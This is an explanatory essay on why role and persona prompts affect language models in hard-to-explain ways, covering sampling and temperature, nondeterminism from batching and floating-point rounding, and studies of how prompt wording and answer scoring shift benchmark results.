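# Why the effects of role and persona prompts on language models are hard to explain

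## What a role prompt is and what needs explaining

A role prompt is text that tells a language model who to be, such as "you are a tax lawyer" or "you are a cardiologist". A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on one. Developers usually put the role in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation and that the person chatting rarely sees. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives a typical example in its developer guide, *Prompting best practices*: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." According to the guide, even one sentence like this affects the model's behaviour and tone.

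Commercial products contain many such lines. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents (programs in which a language model writes and edits software), describes several. OpenCode sends Claude, Codex and Meta models the line "You are OpenCode, the best coding agent on the planet", while other models get a plain description of a command-line tool that helps with software engineering. Presumably someone at OpenCode thought the first prompt suited some models better than others. Hermes, also in the study, adds "Operate like a careful senior engineer" only when it detects coding work.

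### From a sentence to a token

In Anthropic's guide, the Python sentence is followed by a question about how to sort a list of dictionaries by key. The software joins the two into one sequence, with special markers to show where each begins, and splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so the role is roughly ten to twenty tokens long. From then on, only the markers and the order distinguish the role from the question.

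The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and call all the numbers the model computes along the way its activations.

A language model does most of its computation separately at each token position, but attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a small example with three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". The head computes a query vector at the last position and takes its dot product with a key vector at each of the three positions. It converts the results into weights of 31% for "refund", 44% for "order" and 25% for "please". The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors from the three positions,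 and the result feeds into the vector at the last position.

A role sentence can affect the answer only because attention heads at later positions read from the positions it occupies. The program has no Python setting for the role to switch on. Heads can't read from positions after their own, so a role at the very start of the sequence produces the same activations whatever the user goes on to ask, apart from small numerical differences. The question changes how much later positions take from the role, and which parts they take.

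After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each comparison gives a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. The full set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate it with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for a possible next move by a customer-support program:

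| Candidate | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. Temperature changes only how much more likely the highest-scoring option is than the others. The program denies the request about 0.1% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 8% of the time at T = 2. A role changes the scores themselves, before temperature is applied.

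The software now has to select one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here the order look-up. People also call this temperature zero, although the software has to treat that setting as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. At any other temperature, the software uses a pseudo-random number to select a token, and each token's chance of being selected equals its probability.

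Users of many current models can no longer choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets it to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a log of changes to the company's service. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn of similar errors on Claude Haiku 5.5. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1.

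The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next one. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier positions, it stores them in the key-value cache and uses them to compute each new token. The role's entries stay in the cache, so they can influence the five-hundredth word of the answer as well as the first. The answer's own words are added to the cache too. If the role makes a line of code a more likely opening and the model produces one, the rest of the answer continues from that code. A role therefore affects an answer directly, through its own tokens, and indirectly, through the words it has already made more probable. Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and the role can influence that reasoning in the same ways because the same loop produces it.

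This is hard to survey because there are so many possible answers. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just twenty tokens. Nobody can write out everything that the Python sentence does to the distribution over whole answers. Researchers with access to the next-token distribution can read it off at a given point, but for complete answers they have to draw samples.

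### Base models and assistants

The loop is the same in every chat model, but the effect of a role sentence depends on training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns only to predict the next token of existing text, and the result is called a base model. Anthropic notes in its glossary that base models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, and often take considerable skill to prompt. A base model treats "You are a cardiologist" as the start of a document, which might be a training exercise for medical students or a novel in the second person.

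*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) was written when people mostly worked with such models, and its advice fits them. It recommends predicting how GPT-3 would respond to a prompt by modelling "virtual human writer(s)", which means asking who would have written the text and what that person would write next.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and often on human feedback, where people rank alternative answers and the training shifts the model towards the kind they ranked higher. The model then tends to treat "You are a cardiologist" as an instruction about how to answer, but what it learned in pretraining still affects its responses. It is therefore hard to tell from the answer alone whether a role prompt worked because post-training rewarded obedience to such sentences, because text that follows such sentences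 in the pretraining data has a certain character, or both.

### Three puzzles that people run together

"Prompts are unpredictable" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence about the others.

Someone who sends the Python prompt twice may get two different answers, which is called run-to-run variation. Much of it comes from random sampling. Both answers are drawn from the same distribution, and one early difference can change the rest of the text. Sampling doesn't explain all of the variation, since Anthropic warns in its glossary that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Hydari and Iqbal complain that people often conflate the several layers at which variation enters. They also point out that variation matters more once a model acts as well as writes. A database query for customers whose status is "active" differs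 by only a few tokens from a query for "active" or "pending" customers, but it returns a different list of people.

Now suppose the developer changes "specializing in Python" to "who specializes in Python". The meaning is the same to a human reader, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens, which produces different activations and a different distribution. Greedy decoding does not remove this difference. Differences between answers to prompts with the same meaning are called wording sensitivity. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes an extreme case, encountered while building a test of models' values from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that sociologists use to compare societies. Minute changes in phrasing changed the output, so the test asked each question through a dozen related prompts and pooled the replies.

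Developers in the study *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) called prompts "finicky", "fragile" and "sensitive", and one recalled that a minor change of model version "broke almost everything". Part of the trouble is that it is people who judge whether two prompts mean the same thing. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, imagine a comma that a person would dismiss as meaningless but that carries information for a model, because correctly placed commas went along with correct answers to mathematics problems in its training text.

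Suppose, finally, that the developer repeats the experiment many times, in many wordings, and the Python role still shifts the answers the same way. Chance and phrasing no longer explain the shift, so it is a repeatable effect of the role, but nobody can state its cause. A participant in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* described what may have been a similar case. The model's explanations were too long, so the participant added a remark that children of about twelve are not keen readers. The participant said the explanations then became shorter "for some reason". The reason may be that text for reluctant readers tends to be brief, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits a result already seen, and a single anecdote does not establish that the effect would recur.

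An example in an earlier version of Anthropic's guide shows how easily the three merge. The company then called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts" and said it could significantly boost performance in work such as legal analysis. The example showed two analyses of the same software licence. Without a role, the model wrote that the agreement "seems standard", but when given the role of general counsel at a Fortune 500 technology company, it identified unacceptable risks and advised against signing.

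The two answers differ dramatically, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from the words "You are the General Counsel". The guide shows only one answer to each prompt, so chance may have contributed. The second prompt also says that the software is for "our core data infrastructure" and asks for a professional opinion. A lawyer who was told what the software was for might become stricter too. The current guide's advice on roles mentions behaviour and tone but includes no promise of accuracy. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether expert roles make answers more accurate.

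Each puzzle also needs its own test. Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance, but finding out whether an effect survives rewording requires trying paraphrases. Neither test, however thorough, shows what the role does inside the model to produce the effect.

### Spells and alchemy

Many people who wrote prompts in the early 2020s described prompting in terms of magic. By October 2022, the software developer Simon Willison had been comparing prompts to spells for some weeks. In *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?*, Willison (2022) explained that prompt writers lack the specification that normally lets programmers predict what code will do, so they try out fragments, keep those that work, combine them and swap them with other people. For example, the phrase "Trending on artstation" improved the pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, but nobody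 had more than a vague intuition why. Willison thought this was true even of the people who had built the models.

The same post contains the best-known objection to the comparison. Willison did not want the public to conclude that they could never understand these systems, and wrote, "These systems are not magic. They're mathematics." From then on, he would compare prompts to spells only when talking to fellow engineers. The comparison and the objection are more compatible than they may seem. Every step from the Python sentence to the chosen token is arithmetic, and a person with the model's weights can carry out all of it and still be unable to say why one phrase works and a similar one does not.

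The blog Making Science Public (2026) still compares prompts and prompting advice to incantations and magic words. It also notes that companies decorate their AI products with wands and sparkles, and concludes that they chose these symbols deliberately, so on this account some of the air of mystery is marketing.

Researchers who criticised prompting usually called it alchemy. Holtzman and Tan reject that charge and regard prompting as a behavioural science. They trace its bad reputation to two things. Studies had shown that small changes to a prompt could drastically change performance, so many researchers concluded that prompting was untrustworthy. The field had also long preferred new algorithms and training methods to experiments with words. Holtzman and Tan thus attribute the bad reputation mainly to sensitivity to wording, whereas Willison's talk of spells was closer to the puzzle of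 effects that recur reliably but have no known cause.

Practitioners have been as blunt as the critics about how little they understand prompting. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes how a team in 2023 spent hours adjusting the wording of prompts that extracted data from hundreds of scientific reports. The method worked, but the paper calls "the art of prompting" a euphemism for "we do not yet understand what we are doing".

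## Why the same prompt gives different answers

### Chance and temperature

Suppose a model has to choose between three tokens, A, B and C, with scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0. Softmax divides each score by the temperature T, takes the exponential, and divides the result by the sum of the three exponentials. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 1.00, which add up to 14.44, so A's probability is 7.39 / 14.44, or 51.2%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score, so the exponentials become 54.60, 36.60 and 1.00, and A's probability rises to 59.2%.

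| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 51.2% | 59.2% | 88.1% | almost 100% |
| B | 1.8 | 41.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 2 in a billion |
| C | 0 | 6.9% | 1.1% | 2 in a billion | effectively 0 |

Dividing A's probability by B's cancels the sum and leaves exp(0.2 / T). A is therefore 1.2 times as likely as B at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.1 and about 485 million times at T = 0.01. At T = 0.1, C, which is two points behind A, is almost never drawn, but B is still drawn about one time in eight. Lowering the temperature all but eliminates unlikely tokens long before it makes the choice between two tokens with similar scores predictable. Two independent draws from this distribution produce different tokens 56% of the time at T = 1 and 21% of the time at T = 0.1.

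This kind of chance is easy to control. Hydari and Iqbal describe sampling as a lookup. The software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, so that at T = 1 A occupies 0 to 0.512, B occupies 0.512 to 0.931, and C occupies the rest. It then generates a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose range contains it, so a draw of 0.6 always selects B. The pseudo-random numbers come from an algorithm with a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. An answer sampled at T = 1 is therefore repeatable if the seed and the probabilities are exactly the same.

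### Rounding and the size of the batch

They often aren't, because the scores themselves differ slightly from run to run. This is why answers can vary even at temperature zero.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three digits adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it goes from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 three times and ends at 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. The exact total is 1,012. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, keeps only between two and three significant digits.

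A model's scores come from many such sums, so changing the order of addition can change the scores. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, performs thousands of additions at once. One common explanation was that it combines the results in whatever order its cores finish. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a similar explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, writing that parallel operations "can yield different results based on execution order".

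In September 2025 Horace He challenged that explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI research company Thinking Machines Lab that quotes Yuan and colleagues' sentence without naming them. He multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU a thousand times. Each multiplication involved plenty of rounding and parallel work, yet every result was identical to the last bit. GPUs can add numbers in the order they arrive, but according to the post, a language model typically uses no such additions when it generates text.

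He then multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, and rerunning the script gave the same difference. So the order of addition depended on the number of rows but did not vary between runs.

This matters because servers process requests from many users together in batches, since a GPU works most efficiently when it has a lot to do. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the consequence with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When a request is alone in the batch, there is too little work to occupy the chip, so the routine splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each processor takes whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in turn. With the numbers above, a user on a quiet server would get 1,010 and a user on a busy one would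 get 1,000.

The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests, handled in the same way, would produce the same results. But users can't see or control what other people are sending, and the load changes from moment to moment. He concluded that this changing load was the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers. He expects the same effect on other kinds of processor, since the mechanism doesn't depend on GPUs.

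Later work supports this account but has found gaps in it. According to the post, every routine in a model's forward pass (the computation that produces the scores) is repeatable when the batch stays the same. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a counterexample on one type of Nvidia chip, where a rerun matched the first run exactly at only 30% of token positions. The cause was a single attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library, and reruns were identical once the researchers disabled it.

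A second complication, more closely related to role prompts, is that servers often save the keys and values for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. A product's system prompt is an obvious candidate because every conversation begins with it. Reuse changes how many tokens the model processes at once, which changes the order of some sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sends every request alone to rule out the effect of load, and still describes answers that diverge depending on the cache. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared scores computed from scratch with scores computed from a saved beginning. With standard settings on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, only 3 of 14 pairs matched to the last bit for a Llama model. The first person to use a role prompt after a restart may therefore get slightly different scores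 from the second.

### Eighty answers about Richard Feynman

He also measured how much these tiny differences affect a model's output. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

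All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72. When He replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, which always add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all thousand answers were identical.

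The first difference is harmless, since Queens is in New York City. He counted distinct strings and did not check whether any of the 80 differed in their claims about Feynman.

### Precision, hardware and near-ties

Yuan and colleagues measured whether answers were right or wrong when four models took mathematics and programming tests under twelve set-ups. The set-ups combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32, all with greedy decoding. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy in BF16 on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

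The accuracy figure is less alarming than it sounds because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which is much larger, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point. The two models that didn't reason at length varied by less than two points on AIME'24. Still, researchers sometimes report a one- or two-point improvement from a new prompt after a single greedy run, and this evidence suggests that changing servers could produce a difference of that size.

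Precision made the most difference. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits, the AIME'24 results no longer varied. More than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Using FP32 throughout roughly doubles the memory and time needed, so Yuan and colleagues also offer a compromise that stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation.

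They found that near-ties between tokens caused the divergences. In one example, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first set-up and "have" in the second, although the two probabilities in the second differed by only 0.01 percentage points.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied token probabilities instead of the finished text. They ran four models on four types of chip, 50 times per configuration, processing each prompt alongside randomly chosen others. They recorded how much each token's probability changed before any two answers diverged. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed. The substantial changes were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and their size was similar across models and chips.

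Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores varied by about the same amount everywhere, but softmax turns the same change in a score into a larger or smaller change in probability, depending on how probable the token already is. When one token's score changes by a small amount δ at T = 1, its probability p changes by roughly p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.04, a probability of 50% moves by one percentage point and a probability of 99% by only 0.04 of a point.

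However, a middling probability is not enough to change a greedy choice. In the example with A, B and C, A's probability of 51% would move by about a point, but its logit is 0.2 above B's, five times the change in logits, so greedy decoding would still select A. The choice could change only if the top two options were much closer. Fu and colleagues also suggest that these shifts substantially affect text generated at temperatures above zero. This seems overstated for ordinary use, because two draws at T = 1 from probabilities like those in the example already disagree more than half the time, and a shift of about a point hardly changes that. The shifts matter more to someone who has fixed the seed and expects exactly the same output.

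The two studies' findings about batch size seem to conflict because they measured different things. Fu and colleagues kept to one chip, changed the accompanying prompts, and found that probabilities varied more in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size and found more variation in smaller batches. Users can't rely on either result to choose between a quieter and a busier server.

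### How one token becomes a different answer

Near-ties are rare, but a long answer has many chances to contain one. If every token has a probability q of flipping, and the flips are independent, an answer of n tokens remains unchanged with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is about 37%, so about 63% of answers diverge somewhere. At 100 tokens about 10% would diverge, and at 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a model that reasons before it answers, almost all would.

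Real flips cluster at particular places, such as the word after Feynman's date of birth, rather than being spread evenly as in this calculation. A text with no near-ties could run for a long time without a flip. The calculation still shows how a tiny error rate per token can lead to a large one per answer.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tracked how answers diverge in a Llama model with eight billion parameters. They ran 350 real chat requests one at a time, with each answer fixed at 512 tokens, then repeated them on a server under load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first difference, the next usually followed almost at once, because the model continues from whatever it has already written.

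Such token-by-token comparisons make the texts look more different than they would seem to a reader, because one extra word shifts the position of every later word. Final answers vary less than wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, another program for serving models, and the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. The wording can therefore differ often even when the answers mostly agree, at least on problems with a single correct number.

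### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they must add numbers in the same order for one request as for a hundred. They can't adjust how they split up the work to suit the number of requests, which is the flexibility that caused the problem. In He's test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, a thousand short answers took 26 seconds with the standard settings and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. A better attention routine reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard settings.

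The slowdown from making answers repeatable has since depended heavily on the implementation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. Zhao and colleagues found that large models produced up to 74% fewer tokens per second. Gond and colleagues found that the slowdown could also affect requests that didn't need repeatable answers. When one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slow routines, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

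Several groups have therefore looked for ways to keep the fast routines. Most of these routines add numbers in a consistent order as long as the batch size stays the same, so Zhao and colleagues pad the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model writes. Gond and colleagues let the model write at full speed, then recheck its recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and go back if one doesn't match. Xin and colleagues found that many fast routines are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from switching between them as the load changes. By fixing the choice in advance, they kept the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the standard, compared with up to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into its system from training onwards, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead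 of its method for generating text as negligible.

Speed is becoming a weaker objection, but the guarantee has limits. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature as beta. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention routines. With a small Gemma model from Google, all four combinations produced some mismatched scores when the researchers varied the batch, the way the server divided up the prompt, or the reuse of saved computation for the prompt's beginning. A mismatch in the last bit seldom changes a word, but these modes are meant to prevent any mismatch. Qin and colleagues also built their own system, backed by a machine-checked proof, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. Even a proof of this kind applies only to one fixed configuration, and Zhao and colleagues say their own guarantee does not extend to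 different hardware, number formats or software versions.

### What repeatability is worth

A developer with a deterministic server can rerun a failure exactly as it happened, an advantage that even the sharpest critics of deterministic inference accept. If an answer changes after an edit to the role prompt, the developer also knows that the edit caused the change, not other traffic on the server.

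Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that insisting on one answer from a language model "kills" much of what is valuable in it. They point out that a model computes a distribution over answers, and that a single answer hides its uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning and its rare dangerous replies. To support this, they gave 17 models four language-understanding tests, in the original wording and in three altered versions that kept the correct label. They then divided accuracy on the altered versions by accuracy on the original. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling.

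The comparison does not support the conclusion, because the sampling condition took a majority vote over ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, while greedy decoding produced only one answer. Any benefit may therefore have come from the voting. But when the answer is a single token, a vote over many samples tends towards the most probable token, which greedy decoding picks anyway. An advantage for the vote would have to come from longer answers or from something else in the set-up.

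The argument also conflates determinism with greedy decoding. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request. It computes pseudo-random noise from the seed, adds it to the token scores and picks the token with the highest total, which selects each token as often as ordinary sampling would. Joshi and colleagues could have run their ten samples with ten fixed seeds, taken the same vote and obtained bit-for-bit identical results on every repetition, with a longer running time as the only drawback.

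Their point about relying on one greedy answer is still sound. If a model gives a harmful reply to some request 1% of the time, a single greedy run will probably not produce it, and repeating the test on a deterministic server will only give the same answer again. Three hundred samples with different seeds would include at least one such reply about 95% of the time. Joshi and colleagues distinguish between identical bits, a stable distribution of answers and a stable meaning. Studying what a role prompt does to a model usually requires a stable distribution or a stable meaning, and identical bits guarantee neither once the prompt changes.

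Identical answers on every run can be misleading. Suppose tokens A and B have scores of 2.0 and 1.8 and probabilities of 51% and 42%. A deterministic server that uses greedy decoding returns A every time. If a trivial rewording of the prompt raises B's score by 0.3, the server returns B every time. Someone who saw only the answers would report a complete reversal, although A's probability fell only to 45% and B's rose only to 49%.

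## How much wording matters, and how much of that is measurement error

The best-known figures on wording sensitivity come from two studies of models that are now several generations old. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only the formatting of the prompts, not the words. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each with an instruction and one or five solved examples. They changed the spacing, the capitals, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", and whether the options were labelled with letters, digits or Roman numerals. The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of a small model called Falcon, and GPT-3.5.

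For each task, they drew ten formats at random and recorded the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters.

The spread grows with the number of formats tried, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme one. Going from ten formats to twenty would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, and for a typical task it was about four points across 500 formats.

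Finding the right format could not have fixed this. When one format beat another on the smallest Llama 2 model, it also won on the 13-billion-parameter version only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Small edits didn't lead steadily towards a better prompt either. In chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, which is what a random order would give.

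In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left roughly 200 per task. They then tested up to sixteen open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models. One task asked for a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the score of Flan-T5-large, a small Google model, by 28 points on average and raised that of the next larger model in the same family by 46.

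The published accuracies for this exercise all fit fractions of 26, which suggests one question per letter of the alphabet, so each answer changes the accuracy by almost four points. But the larger model scored 19% with one instruction and 81% with another, or 5 and 21 letters correct, which is too large a difference to be chance. The instruction also affected rankings, and on one reasoning task a model called T0pp came first of eleven with one instruction and ninth with another.

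### Scores worse than guessing

Some of these results are suspicious because the low scores are well below chance. Mizrahi and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, which of two words rhymed with a third. It scored 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did. Random guessing would score about 50%.

To score 8%, a model has to choose the wrong word almost every time or give answers that the scoring script doesn't accept. The comma may also have made the question ambiguous, because "Which word is a rhyme for 'cat', 'dog' or 'hat'?" could be read as asking for a new word that rhymes with any of the three. A model that supplied one would have misunderstood the question, but the score would not measure whether it could recognise a rhyme.

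Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways, and the choice made a large difference. Their main method, ranking, takes the valid option to which the model gives the highest probability, so the answer is always valid. The alternative, prefix matching, checks whether the model's reply begins with the correct answer. With prefix matching, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. For Falcon, the format mostly affected whether the script could recognise an answer, because accuracy rose and fell almost exactly with the share of replies that began with any valid option, right or wrong (the correlations were between 0.93 and 0.96).

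The two methods could even disagree about which format was better. One task asked the model to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype, with the labels "passage" and "answer" either followed by a colon or not:

| Scoring method | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4% | 83% |
| Prefix matching | 61% | 33% |

A researcher who used ranking would conclude that colons make this prompt much worse, while one who used prefix matching would recommend them. Ranking isn't obviously more trustworthy, because its 4% accuracy is far below the 25% that guessing would give, and unrecognised replies can't explain the shortfall.

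In *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argued that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in the literature came from how answers were scored. They tested seven newer models on six benchmarks, using greedy decoding and twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the replies in the traditional way and then again with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

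The most striking result was for Gemma-2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. With traditional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

The traditional scoring on ARC-Challenge compared the probabilities of the options, as ranking does. It didn't read any text, although people often summarise this result as a failure of rigid text matching. Several templates asked for a reply in a set form, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that is about to write "I" may give very little probability to any of the options, and comparing four tiny probabilities may reveal little about its eventual answer. Hua and colleagues did not test this step separately, but it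 would explain how a model that gets 90% of the questions right could score no better than chance.

The judge could also introduce error, so they checked it. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same averages and standard deviations as the Gemini judge on ARC-Challenge. Human annotators mostly agreed with the Gemini judge, though less so on questions about long stories. A program can also grade consistently if it compares answers carefully. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the traditional method simplified each expression and tested whether it was equivalent to the correct one, and its results were about as steady as the judge's.

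The effect also appears in an older model, a chat version of Llama 2, where the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge did the scoring. The original scoring therefore probably inflated some of the early findings, although Sclar and colleagues used different tasks and prompts.

The evidence on rankings is weaker than it looks. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper also reports 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but that figure includes three commercial models. If those score well above the rest, they stay above them whatever the wording, which raises the agreement.

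Whether a badly formatted answer counts as measurement error also depends on how the model is used. A person can understand "I would go with the second one", but a program that accepts only the letter B can't use that answer, so for the program's developer it is a real failure of the model.

### Typos, spaces and paraphrases

The dispute didn't end there. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta that first appeared in March and that they revised in October, still found substantial losses in commercial models released in 2025. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in fifteen ways, which they sorted into four groups. The table gives the loss in percentage points for the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the benchmarks:

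| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing, split, merged or missing words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 7.49 | 9.42 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| An added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.83 | 1.88 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrases | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

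The table slightly exaggerates the top row's losses relative to the others, because that row shows the worst of six changes and the others show the worst of three. But the individual results show the same pattern. Typos lowered Claude's score by 4.28 points, and none of the three kinds of paraphrase lowered it by more than 0.38. Typos lowered GPT-5's score by 9.32 points, and the paraphrases lowered it by between 4.55 and 5.66. Claude's largest loss, the 6.49 in the table, came from runs of extra spaces.

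With the default settings, each word had a 50% chance of being altered. Romanou and colleagues used a judge model to check that the altered questions still had the same answers, and it found five failures among 2,400. The altered questions may still have been harder to read. A person might also make more mistakes on an exam with typos in half the words, so the four-point loss is not necessarily peculiar to language models.

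The paraphrases may have the opposite bias. GPT-4o wrote them, and a language model may reword an awkward question in the kind of English that other models process most easily. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under nearly all the milder changes, including split words, an added persona and rephrased questions, but almost nothing when the prompt had extra characters around it. Similar losses from such different changes suggest a common cause, though it can't be identified from the averages. The loss also varied across benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the paraphrase loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with other settings.

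The objection about scoring applies here too. The instructions told each model to put its answer letter inside a special tag, and a program collected only what was in the tag, so a correct answer outside it would presumably count as wrong. When the prompt included solved examples, adding a persona reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 16%, and putting quotation marks around the prompt reduced it to 11%. Guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25% on average. Much of the apparent harm from personas may therefore come from a small model failing to use the tag.

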